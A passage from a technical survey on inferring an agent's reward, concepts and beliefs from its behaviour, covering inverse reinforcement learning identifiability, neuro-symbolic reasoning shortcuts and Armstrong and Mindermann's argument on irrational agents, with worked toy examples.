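The rewired levers are consistent with these results. Shaping is supposed to be safe under any dynamics, and the room reward looks like the lever reward shaped with Φ = −2.77 in the red room and 0 in the blue one, but the room reward and the shaped lever reward match only on transitions that happen under the original wiring. Under that wiring, pulling left in the red room never leads to the blue one. For that transition, the shaped lever reward is −0.22 + 0 + 2.77 = 2.55, while the room reward is 1.16.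 Turning the lever reward into the room reward therefore takes redistribution as well as shaping, and the redistribution matters once the levers are rewired.

The proof of the transfer theorem relies on redistribution, which is possible only if the reward can depend on the next state as well as the present state and action. Without that dependence, v can still be chosen freely, and rewards that fit the same policy can still lead to very different behaviour when the environment changes. If v is 1,000 in the red room and 0 in the blue room, Cao and colleagues' formula gives a third reward that exactly fits the original policy of pulling left 80 percent of the time. If wear then makes the left lever lead to the blue room 1 percent of the time, an agent with the lever reward still pulls left 80 percent of the time, and one with the room reward does so 79.8 percent of the time. An agent with the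 third reward pulls left only 3 percent of the time.

### A second environment or a second discount factor

Behaviour in one environment leaves v open because the agent's choices combine immediate reward with the value of what comes later. A second environment can separate the two. Suppose two agents have the same reward f but different dynamics or discount factors. The formula gives f twice, once for each agent, and the two expressions must be equal:

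λ log π₁(a|s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′|s, a) v₁(s′) + v₁(s) = λ log π₂(a|s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′|s, a) v₂(s′) + v₂(s)

Each pair of state and action gives one such equation, so there are nk equations for 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues proved that the observer can recover the reward up to an added constant if the two environments differ enough for these equations to determine the values up to a constant.

The rewired levers meet this condition. An observer who sees the agent pull left 80 percent of the time before the rewiring and right 80 percent afterwards can conclude that it has the room reward. This inference requires the agent to know about the rewiring, because otherwise it would keep pulling left to reach the red room.

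Changing the discount factor also distinguishes the two rewards here. At γ = 0.9, an agent with the room reward pulls left 92 percent of the time, because it gives more weight to where it will be next. An agent with the lever reward stays at 80 percent. An experimenter can rewire levers, though, and can rarely set how much an animal or a person cares about the future.

A deadline can help an observer tell the two rewards apart, as a second discount factor can. Suppose the task ends after a fixed number of steps and nothing that happens later matters. An agent with the room reward has no reason to prefer either lever on the last pull, so it pulls left half the time, compared with 80 percent of the time on every earlier pull. An agent with the lever reward stays at 80 percent to the end. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which an observer can identify the reward, up to a constant, from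 one agent with a deadline. The observer must know the reward for the final state, and the reward must be the same at every step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula for rewards that may change over time. In that case the observer can choose v separately for each step before the deadline, so different rewards again fit the same policy.

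Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check directly, so *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns it into a calculation. For each action a, let P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ be the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments. Placing I − γ₁P₁ₐ and I − γ₂P₂ₐ side by side for each action, then stacking these pairs, gives a single matrix. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. For the original and rewired levers, the matrix has four rows and rank 3, which meets the condition.

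Rolland and colleagues tested this on 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. They also tested it on a grid of 100 squares. Observing two experts there was enough to recover the reward up to a constant, whether the experts had different chances of a random move (40 and 20 percent) or different discount factors.

An environment can pass the rank test and still be of little use. If the second discount factor is 0.51 instead of 0.5, the room reward predicts 80.4 percent left pulls and the lever reward predicts 80 percent. The equations have a unique solution up to a constant, but the observer would need thousands of pulls to find it. Rolland and colleagues give a stricter test for observers who know the dynamics only approximately, which requires the matrix to be far enough from any matrix of lower rank.

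### Rewards that no environment reveals

Some ambiguity about the reward remains however many environments we observe the agent in. Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its present value, and not on the agent's actions or anything else in the state. The colour of the next object in the sorting task is an example. Suppose we add a reward of 5 whenever a red object appears, whether or not the agent picks it. The agent cannot make red objects appear more often, so its policy stays the same in every environment where colour is exogenous. But if the agent could paint objects red, the added reward might lead it to do so.

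For many purposes, an observer doesn't need the exact reward. Rolland and colleagues also ask when every reward that fits two environments gives an optimal policy in a third. They give another rank condition, which holds exactly when watching an expert in the third environment would not narrow the possible rewards further. In one test, they added wind to a grid, and its direction changed at random regardless of what the agent did. No number of experts could identify the reward, but after four experts with different winds, adding more did not narrow the possible rewards further. A reward fitted to those four experts produced an optimal policy under a new distribution of winds.

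Knowing which features the reward depends on can remove the remaining ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With 400 states, the matrix had rank 552 rather than the required 799, so observing two firms with different amounts of randomness was not enough to identify the reward. The researchers then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: the firm's sales, its remaining capital and its investment. With this assumption, they recovered the weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly. The assumption also fixed the reward's additive constant, because no weighted sum of the three quantities is the same in every state.

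One environment can be enough to identify the reward if the observer makes strong enough assumptions about it. If the observer knows that the lever-pulling agent's reward depends only on the room, the room reward in the table is the only one that fits, apart from an added constant. Rolland and colleagues point out that the rank condition for this case is the same as the one for two discount factors in a single environment. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses the rank of the dynamics to determine when such state-only rewards transfer. But if the observer wrongly assumes that only the room matters, and the agent likes the left lever, the calculation will still return the room reward, which fits the data perfectly. The data won't reveal the mistake until someone rewires the levers. The same is true if the observer has misjudged how rational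 the agent is.

### Choosing the environments

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies an observer who chooses the environments in which the agent acts. The agent's reward depends only on the state. The agent always acts optimally, so the observer can't learn from how often it makes mistakes. Amin and Singh separate two causes of ambiguity. The first is a matter of representation, like counting in cents instead of dollars. Multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding the same constant to every reward never changes what an optimal agent does in any environment. The second is having run too few experiments, which accounts for all other ambiguity between non-constant rewards. They set aside the constant reward, which no experiment can exclude.

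If the experimenter can wire any state to any other, a short procedure finds the reward:

1. Pair up the states, and in each pair let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state. Its choice reveals which is better. Drop the worse state in each pair and repeat until one state is left, which is the best. Find the worst state in a similar way.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there forever and a gamble that leads permanently to either the worst state or the best. Adjust the odds by repeated halving until the agent is close to indifferent.

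Suppose the agent is indifferent between a given state and a gamble with a 30 percent chance of the best state and a 70 percent chance of the worst. The given state's reward is then 30 percent of the way from the worst to the best. Because the experimenter can test all the states at once, the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), for d states and precision ε. A hundred states and a precision of 0.01 would take roughly 20 experiments.

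Few experimenters have this much control, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze. In their example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. This could mean that it values only x, or that it also values another square y a little and passes through y when that adds no steps. In further mazes, the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. Amin and Singh proved that choosing each maze to eliminate as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible takes only slightly more experiments than the best strategy.

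They also simulated mazes of 100 squares in which one square had a reward of 10 and five had a reward of 1. They tried several versions of Ng and Russell's heuristic on 100 of these mazes, one at a time. Even the best version misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers the case where the observer has limited data and so doesn't know the experts' policies exactly. It gives conditions under which demonstrations from two experts with sufficiently different dynamics produce a reward that transfers to any dynamics. It also gives conditions under which one expert is enough for the reward to transfer to slightly different dynamics. Without such conditions, one expert isn't always enough, since the reward built from v = 1,000 failed after a change of 1 percent.

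Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine this approach with Amin and Singh's. Their method first records the expert's behaviour under each available dynamics in turn to roughly estimate the reward. It then chooses the dynamics that will most reduce the remaining uncertainty. They prove that the learned reward transfers to any dynamics, and that the rate at which it improves with more data doesn't depend on how many dynamics are available. In their experiments, choosing the dynamics greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

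Some environments reveal more about an agent's reward than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same kinds of squares in different layouts. With unlimited feedback in the first grid, a learner finds a reward that works in both, but with unlimited feedback in the second, it can end up with a reward that fails in the first. The grids differ in which combinations of squares their routes let the learner compare. If every route to the exit crossed two grey squares, for example, the agent's choice of route could not show whether its reward penalises grey squares.

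### Picking one reward from those that fit

When an observer has data from only one environment but must predict behaviour in another, more demonstrations may narrow the possible rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators, each with a known limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best. It keeps only the rewards consistent with all the limits. Adding demonstrators never enlarges this set, and the paper proves when it shrinks. But rewards that make every action equally good always remain, because no demonstrator falls short under them, so the method needs a further rule to choose a useful reward.

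*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) groups such rules into three types. Some methods use any reward that fits, with no assurance that it is right. Others choose the policy that does best under the least favourable reward that fits, which can be too cautious. A third group averages over the rewards that fit, which requires choosing a weight for each. Lazzati and Metelli proved that giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 can make some policies more probable than others before the observer has seen any data. They instead used a weighting that treats all policies in the original environment equally.

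For an agent that maximises reward plus entropy, the average of the rewards that fit its policy is log π(a|s), up to scale and a constant. This follows from Cao and colleagues' formula because Lazzati and Metelli's weighting treats v and −v equally, so the terms containing v average to zero and only the logarithm of the policy remains. For an optimal agent, the average reward in the states it visits is 1 for the observed action and 0 for every other action.

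For the lever-pulling agent, log π(a|s) is the lever reward. The average reward therefore predicts that the agent will still prefer the left lever after the rewiring, even though some of the rewards in the average would make it switch. Lazzati and Metelli ran a similar test on a grid, where they reversed every arrow so that "left" moved the agent right. Planning with the average reward produced policies that largely repeated the expert's original actions. That may be a sensible compromise when the observer knows nothing else, but an expert who wanted to reach a particular square would have chosen the opposite actions.

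Other methods choose a reward by convention. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy, which they call an anchor. They compare two ways of using the resulting reward in a new environment. One estimates the reward first and then plans with it, while the other solves both problems together. Solving them together makes the result much less sensitive to small errors in the first problem, and a simulation of sepsis treatment agreed with this prediction. With unlimited data, though, both methods give the same answer, which depends on the anchor.

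More data also has limited value in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026), which studies rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The paper proves that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This error counts combinations of weights more heavily the more they affect behaviour, and ignores combinations that have no effect. It can therefore shrink towards zero while those combinations remain unknown.

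For the two levers, a natural anchor requires the rewards for pulling left and right to average zero in each room. The only reward that fits both this and the observed policy is 0.69 for the left lever and −0.69 for the right, in both rooms. This is the lever reward plus a constant. If the agent actually wants to be in the red room, the prediction for the rewired levers will be wrong, and further demonstrations with the original wiring will only make the observer more certain of that prediction.

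## How a change in one internal part can hide a change in another

The prediction about the rewired levers assumes that the observer already knows how the agent turns its reward into actions, but an observer usually has to infer several parts of an agent at once. Suppose again that an agent's policy is g(e(s)), where g acts on the internal description e(s). If e contains an error, the agent can still act correctly when g gives the same output for the right description and the wrong one, or when g contains a second error that cancels the first. Anderson's rival theories of imagery are an example of cancellation, because their processes undid the change in representation.

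The same thing can happen with other pairs of parts:

| First part | Second part | What the observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | A known rule | Answers |
| Features | Unknown weights, or an unknown rule | Rewards or answers |
| A reward function | An unknown way of planning | A policy |

### Right answers from wrong concepts

A neuro-symbolic model combines a neural network with a logical rule. The network takes an image and outputs concepts, such as whether the image contains a pedestrian, and the rule turns these concepts into an answer. Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so developers usually train the network on the right answers alone. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) analysed how such a network can reach the right answers through the wrong concepts, which they call a reasoning shortcut.

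Let c be the true concepts in an image, α(c) the concepts that the network outputs, and β the rule. The network answers correctly if β(α(c)) = β(c) for every c in the training data. If this holds even though α changes at least one c, the network has learned a shortcut, which is a relabelling of the concepts that leaves every answer unchanged.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) counts the shortcuts in a small example. Each image shows two bits, and the right answer is "yes" if exactly one of them is 1.

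| True bits | Right answer | Network that flips both bits | Network that merges pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | no | 11 | 00 |
| 01 | yes | 10 | 01 |
| 10 | yes | 01 | 01 |
| 11 | no | 00 | 00 |

Both networks answer every image correctly. If a network can relabel each pair of bits freely, 00 and 11 can each become either 00 or 11, which gives four possibilities. The pairs 01 and 10 likewise give four, so 4 × 4 = 16 relabellings are consistent with the correct answers, including the one that changes nothing.

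Suppose instead that the network must read both bits in the same way. It can leave both bits alone, flip both, set both to 0 or set both to 1. The last two would make the answer "no" for every image, so only the first two relabellings fit.

The agent with a mismatch detector applied the same rule to its two detectors. An observer who knew the rule and saw the agent handle all four kinds of object would still have 16 possibilities for what the detectors respond to. In one of them, the first detector responds to colour and the second never switches on.

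*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives a general formula for how many unrestricted relabellings of the concepts keep every answer correct. If n combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, they contribute a factor of nⁿ, and the total is the product of the factors for all the answers. If the question is whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s, each answer has four combinations, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 such relabellings. If the network's concepts must also contain enough information to rebuild the image, no two combinations can share a label, so n! replaces nⁿ and 576 relabellings still remain. Labelling the true concepts for one combination removes one factor of n, so the amount of labelling needed to exclude every shortcut grows with the number of combinations.

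Changing the rule can rule out more wrong readings. If the answer is the sum of the two bits, only 01 and 10 share an answer, so 4 free relabellings fit. If the network must also read both bits in the same way, only the correct reading fits. Flipping both bits no longer works, because it would turn 00 into 11 and change the sum from 0 to 2.

The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues presents a more general version of this result, due to Wang, Tsamoura and Roth. When a network processes k inputs in the same way, low error on the answers guarantees low error on the concepts if the rule gives a different answer for each concept when all k inputs share it. But the bound on concept error shrinks only as the kth root of the answer error, so with two inputs, reducing the bound a hundredfold requires reducing the answer error ten-thousandfold.

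Shortcuts also appear in trained networks. In 2023 experiments, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained three types of neuro-symbolic model on all eight combinations of the three-bit task, giving the network the bits themselves instead of images. They kept 30 nearly perfect runs of each type, and all 90 had learned a shortcut. When the task was adding two handwritten digits, between 83 and 100 percent of runs learned one, depending on the type of model. When the experimenters made the network process each bit or digit separately, no run learned a shortcut on either task.

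### Pedestrians and red lights

Suppose a self-driving car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians will still stop in the right places. A network that outputs "red light" for both and never outputs "pedestrian" will too.

In the sorting task, the observer could not separate "red" from "round" because there were no red squares or blue round objects. Here, even training data that includes every combination of pedestrians and red lights, or every possible image, can fail to separate the right concepts from the wrong ones. The rule gives the same answer for a pedestrian as for a red light, so the answers don't reveal which one was there. If the car also needs a green light to go, seven of the eight combinations of the three concepts mean "stop", and by the formula, 7⁷ = 823,543 relabellings fit exhaustive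 data.

The confusion does no harm while the car keeps the same rule. But someone might reuse the network in an ambulance, which is allowed to pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrians are in the road. If the network outputs "red light" when there is a pedestrian, the ambulance will drive on. The confusion would also undermine a formal safety check. If the "pedestrian" output responds to red lights, a proof that the car stops whenever that output is 1 would not show that the car stops for pedestrians.

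Marconato and colleagues tested a neuro-symbolic model on real driving scenes with 21 concepts. Its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 100, was 71 for actions but only 39 for concepts. Adding concept labels to the training raised the concept score to 61 and lowered the action score to 68. A developer who compared the two models only on their action scores would have picked the one with the lower concept score.

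Training the same network on a second rule can rule out shortcuts without the need for concept labels. In the two-bit example, suppose the network must also output whether at least one bit is 1. The number of free relabellings that fit falls from 16 to 4, and only the correct one remains if the network reads both bits in the same way. When the experimenters tried this with handwritten digits, models trained only to add had concept scores of about 0, those trained only to multiply scored between 38 and 78, and those trained to do both scored at least 98. A second rule helps because the same hidden part has to fit both sets of data, which is also why a second environment can help to identify a reward. The developer still has to find a rule that treats the confused concepts differently.

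### How hard it is to rule shortcuts out

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. In one example, a network has four outputs, which should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require the first and last outputs to add up to 3, and the middle two to do the same. If each output must stand for a different digit, eight assignments satisfy the rules. Either pair of outputs can take 0 and 3, leaving 1 and 2 for the other pair, and the two outputs within each pair can swap digits.

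This suggests testing for shortcuts by exchanging two digits in a valid assignment. If the result is still valid, there is a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues proved that a task without shortcuts always passes this test, but that a task can pass and still have shortcuts. Suppose three outputs should stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each output to be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. The assignments (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all satisfy the rules. Exchanging any two digits breaks a rule, so the task passes the test, but it still has shortcuts because moving all three digits along by one gives another valid assignment.

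A few labels can break such symmetries. In the three-output example, labelling any one output determines the other two. In the four-output example, labelling the first output as 0 leaves two of the eight assignments possible, and one more label identifies the correct one.

Checking for shortcuts is hard in the worst case. An alternative assignment proves that a task has a shortcut if it satisfies the rules, which can be checked quickly. Showing that a task has no shortcuts means excluding every alternative, and Takemura and colleagues proved that this problem is coNP-complete. A fast method that always worked would therefore also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is generally thought to be harder still. Finding the smallest set of extra labels, from a fixed list of options, that removes the shortcuts is NP-hard.

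Some practical tasks are still quick to check. The researchers' program took about half a second or less to find shortcuts or rule them out in each of eight benchmark tasks. In four tasks it reached its limit of 10,000 alternatives. Removing the shortcuts took one or two labels in the digit tasks, but a driving task needed a label for each of its 21 outputs. The program checked the driving rules against only a few artificial examples, so fewer labels might be enough with a full training set. The program also needs explicitly written rules, which an ordinary neural network doesn't provide.

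### When the weights are unknown too

Researchers often model a reward as a weighted sum of features. Let φ(s) be the list of features of a state and w the list of weights, so that R(s) = wᵀφ(s), which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. Now choose any invertible matrix M and change both parts:

φ′(s) = Mφ(s)

w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw

If the features change from φ to φ′ = Mφ and the weights change so that w′ᵀ = wᵀM⁻¹, the reward stays the same in every state: w′ᵀφ′(s) = wᵀM⁻¹Mφ(s) = wᵀφ(s). Because the change only recodes the same reward, we can't tell the two versions apart in any environment.

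Suppose an agent values an object's redness A and doesn't care about its roundness B, so its weights are 1 and 0. A second agent uses the rotated features P = (A − B)/√2 and Q = (A + B)/√2, with a weight of 0.71 on each. Its reward is 0.71P + 0.71Q = A, so it wants the same thing as the first agent. If a developer sets each agent's second weight to 0, the first agent is unaffected, but the second agent's reward becomes 0.71P = 0.5A − 0.5B. It now values redness half as much and dislikes roundness.

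The new features may also match the old ones only in the states that the observer has seen. Let φ′(s) = Mφ(s) + d(s), where d(s) is zero in every observed state. The reward then changes by w′ᵀd(s), which can take any value in other states. For example, suppose the observer has seen only red round objects and blue square ones, and a feature that is 1 for red and −1 for blue becomes 1 for round and −1 for square. The familiar objects keep the same values, but for a red square d is −2, so with a weight of 1 the reward for picking it changes from 1 to −1.

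Even if the observer knows that the reward depends on exactly these two features, the familiar objects reveal only that the weights add up to 1:

| Weight on colour | Weight on shape | Red round (seen) | Blue square (seen) | Red square (unseen) | Blue round (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 5 | −5 |

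An observer who knows the features can work out both weights from one more fact, the reward for a red square, but an observer who doesn't know the features needs more than that. A reward of 1 for the red square fits both an agent whose only feature is "red" and one whose only feature is "red or round", and the two differ on blue round objects. Rolland and colleagues avoided this problem with their simulated firm because they knew the features in advance.

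### Learning the concepts and the rule together

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, study networks that learn both the concepts and the rule that turns them into answers. The researchers accept learned concepts that differ from the true ones only in their order and by an invertible relabelling of each concept, as long as the rule undoes these changes. Any other combination of concepts and rule that fits the training answers perfectly is a joint reasoning shortcut.

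In the two-bit example with free relabelling, suppose the learned rule outputs "yes" for n of the four combinations of concepts. The two pairs of bits whose right answer is "yes" can each be mapped to any of those n combinations, and the other two pairs to any of the remaining 4 − n. That gives n²(4 − n)² relabellings for each rule. There are four rules with n = 1, six with n = 2 and four with n = 3, so the total is 4 × 9 + 6 × 16 + 4 × 9 = 168. Only 8 of these have the right concepts and rule up to order and relabelling, which leaves 160 joint shortcuts, compared with 15 shortcuts when the rule was known.

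The gap grows quickly in larger tasks. When the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts if the rule is known and about 100,000 if the network has to learn it.

They also prove when the concepts and rule can be identified. Each image must determine its true concepts, and these must determine the answer. Splitting the model's confidence between two combinations of concepts with different answers must also never make it more confident in an answer than committing to one combination would. Under these conditions, if no joint shortcut gives every combination of concepts one definite label, then no shortcut that mixes labels exists either. Every model that fits unlimited data perfectly then has the right concepts and rule, up to order and relabelling. The theorem replaces a search through infinitely many mixtures with a finite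 count, though that count may be enormous.

Their experiments show how two wrong parts can together produce right answers. They trained networks to decide whether the sum of two handwritten digits was odd. In each training pair, both digits were even, both were odd, or an odd digit came before an even one. A network can answer all of these correctly by reducing each digit to 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, then subtracting the second number from the first. The result is 1 when the sum is odd and 0 when it is even. But if an even digit comes before an odd one, the result is −1, which is wrong.

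The experimenters then tested the networks on pairs in which an even digit came before an odd one. During training, some networks had received extra labels for the digits, the correct output of the rule, or both. A perfect F1 score is 1.

| Extra labels in training | Score on familiar kinds of pair | Score on even-then-odd pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Digits only | 0.97 | 0.40 |
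| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Correcting only one part was not enough. The network with labels for both the concepts and the rule succeeded, but its rule scored only 0.69 when the experimenters gave it the true digits of the unfamiliar pairs. The rule scored higher with the network's own concepts, so some errors in the concepts and the rule may have cancelled out, though this result varied a lot between runs. Bortolotti and colleagues also tried several methods that don't need labels, including training the network to rebuild the image, but none made the concepts or the rule more accurate.

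### When the agent may be irrational

People make systematic mistakes, so an observer who wants to infer a person's goals also has to work out how well the person pursues them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner maps any reward function to a policy and includes all the person's biases. The observer knows the person's policy π exactly and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

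One possible planner returns the policy π whatever the reward function is, so every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces π. Without assumptions about the planner, we therefore can't rule out any reward function from the policy alone.

Take an agent that always goes to the red room, pulling the left lever under the original wiring and the right lever after the rewiring. All these pairs produce its policy:

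| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for being in the red room | Chooses the best plan |
| 0 for everything | Returns the observed policy, whatever the reward |
| 1 for each action the agent actually takes, 0 for others | Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for each action the agent actually takes, 0 for others | Chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| −1 for being in the red room | Chooses the worst plan |

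An observer who knows that the agent plans well can rewire the levers to find out whether it likes the red room or the left lever. Rewiring doesn't help here, because every pair in the table reproduces the agent's actions under both wirings. The same is true for any number of environments, because we can include the environment in the description of the state, and each pair will then reproduce the whole policy.

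Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three pairs degenerate. In the first, the planner ignores the reward. In the last row of the table, the errors cancel instead. For any planner p, −p is the planner that treats a reward R as p would treat −R, so −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R.

As far as the agent's own behaviour goes, the reversed pair is only a change of notation, since minimising a cost is the same as maximising a reward. But the difference matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. A helper who accepts the first pair will take the agent to the red room, while one who accepts the reversed pair will keep it out. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

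### Why simplicity does not favour the intended pair

A natural response is to choose the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They argue as follows:

1. Running a planner on its reward gives the policy. A program for any pair that fits therefore becomes a program for π with a few extra lines, so π is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.
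2. Given π, it takes only a few lines to write each of the three degenerate pairs.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair that fits.
4. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward also takes only a few lines, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the intended one.
5. The intended pair has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. This takes information that π doesn't contain, so the intended pair is more complex than the degenerate ones.

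The first four steps hold in any programming language that can express these operations briefly, but the fifth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that people disagree about which choices are rational and sometimes change their minds. If a short procedure could derive the intended pair from a policy, they would expect someone to have found it after thousands of years of thought about rationality. This is reasonable evidence, but a short procedure could exist without matching every human judgement.

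If the fifth step fails, simplicity might still not favour the intended pair. A difference of "a few lines" can also matter more than it seems to. A common way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its program, so a 20-bit difference makes one pair about a million times more probable than another. But which pair has the shorter program can depend on the programming language. One could even design a language in which the intended pair has the shortest program, but this would require already knowing the intended pair.

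Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the planner that ignores its reward, because it takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other degenerate pairs could divide the complexity in any proportion, and reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward hardly changes how the complexity is divided.

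### What modest assumptions restore

Armstrong and Mindermann think a few assumptions about the planner and the reward might make it possible to infer preferences from data. They call these assumptions "normative" because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which observation alone cannot establish. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

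Two assumptions are enough to narrow down the reward of the agent that always goes to the red room. The first is that the agent gets more reward than it would by acting at random. This excludes both pairs in which the planner chooses the worst option, and the pair with no reward, where every policy does equally well. The second is that the reward depends only on which room the agent is in. This excludes a reward for doing whatever the agent does. The only rewards that still fit are higher for the red room.

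This identifies what the agent prefers, but not how strongly. Suppose the agent makes random mistakes and pulls the left lever 80 percent of the time under the original wiring. With γ = 0.5, the red room's reward exceeds the blue room's by

λ log(0.8/0.2)/0.5 = 2.77λ

where a larger λ means a more erratic agent. A negative λ would describe an agent that favours worse actions, which is the noisy version of the reversed pair. Assuming that the agent does better than chance makes λ positive, but doesn't determine its size.

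To rank two preferences by strength, a helper needs to know how carefully the person makes each choice. Suppose a traveller chooses tea over coffee 80 percent of the time and a window seat over an aisle seat 95 percent of the time. In a single choice, the difference in reward between the options is λ times the logarithm of the odds, where λ is larger when the traveller chooses less carefully. If λ is 1 for both choices, the differences are 1.39 for the drink and 2.94 for the seat, so the seat matters more. If the traveller pays less attention to drinks and λ is 3 for that choice, the difference for the drink is 4.16, so the drink matters more.

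The assumptions can also be false. Suppose an agent wants to be in the blue room but always mixes up the levers. It will go to the red room every time, and an observer who assumes it does better than chance will become more and more certain it wants to be there. Human mistakes are rarely this consistent, but many are systematic. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Anyone who models mistakes as random will take a repeated mistake for a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a promising attempt to avoid this with a learned planner that starts with random errors and then adapts to the agent's systematic ones, but it still depends on the agent being close to rational.

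Even when an agent acts rationally on its beliefs, its behaviour may not reveal its goal. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to charm him, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. Given her beliefs, calling is the right choice in both cases, even though the two rewards are exact opposites.

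If we assume that Alice plays sensibly, we could tell which of the two she wants by watching her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. We might also be able to tell by reading the algorithm in her head, since one version would estimate her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. But we would have to know that the part labelled "estimate from the cards" really does that, just as someone inspecting the self-driving car would have to know that its "pedestrian" output responds to pedestrians.

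## Beliefs: what a policy reveals about the agent's model of the world

Alice's call did not reveal what she wanted, because it also depended on what she thought Bob was holding. If we knew that she wanted the money, we could infer from her call that she probably rated her hand above Bob's. So an observer who knows an agent's goal can try to work out its world model, which is its explicit or implicit account of how the world responds to actions. Reward inference with known dynamics is the reverse problem, in which the observer knows how the world responds to actions and tries to work out the agent's goal.

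How much a policy reveals about an agent's model of the world depends on how many different conditions the agent handles well. If it handles enough of them, its policy determines a model of its environment almost completely. If an observer has seen the agent in only one environment, the observer may be unable to predict its next decision from its policy there.

### Agents that adapt to interventions

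*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that knows what intervention has been made on its environment before it makes a decision. If the agent decides well after enough different interventions, one can infer from its decisions the causal relations among all the variables that influence its reward, including variables it never observes.

Suppose the sorting agent has to pick or leave an object inside a closed box. Picking a round object earns 1, picking a square one earns −1, and leaving either earns 0. Half of the objects are red. Of the red objects, 80 percent are round, and of the blue ones, 60 percent are. Red clay may be easier to make round, or someone may shape the objects first and tend to paint the round ones red. The percentages fit both explanations, but making every object red would increase the share of round objects only under the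 first.

Suppose the agent's choices rest on the first story. If every object is red, picking is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so the agent picks. That tells the observer only that the agent's model makes more than half of these objects round. To find out how many, the observer can use a mixture. With probability q the factory just makes the object red, and otherwise it makes it red and square. If p is the share of round objects when the factory sets only the colour, picking is worth

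q(2p − 1) − (1 − q) = 2pq − 1

The agent should therefore start picking when q passes 1/(2p). The observer varies q, finds the switching point and solves for p:

1. With every object red, the agent switches at q = 0.625, so p is 0.8.
2. With every object blue, it switches at q = 0.833, so p is 0.6.
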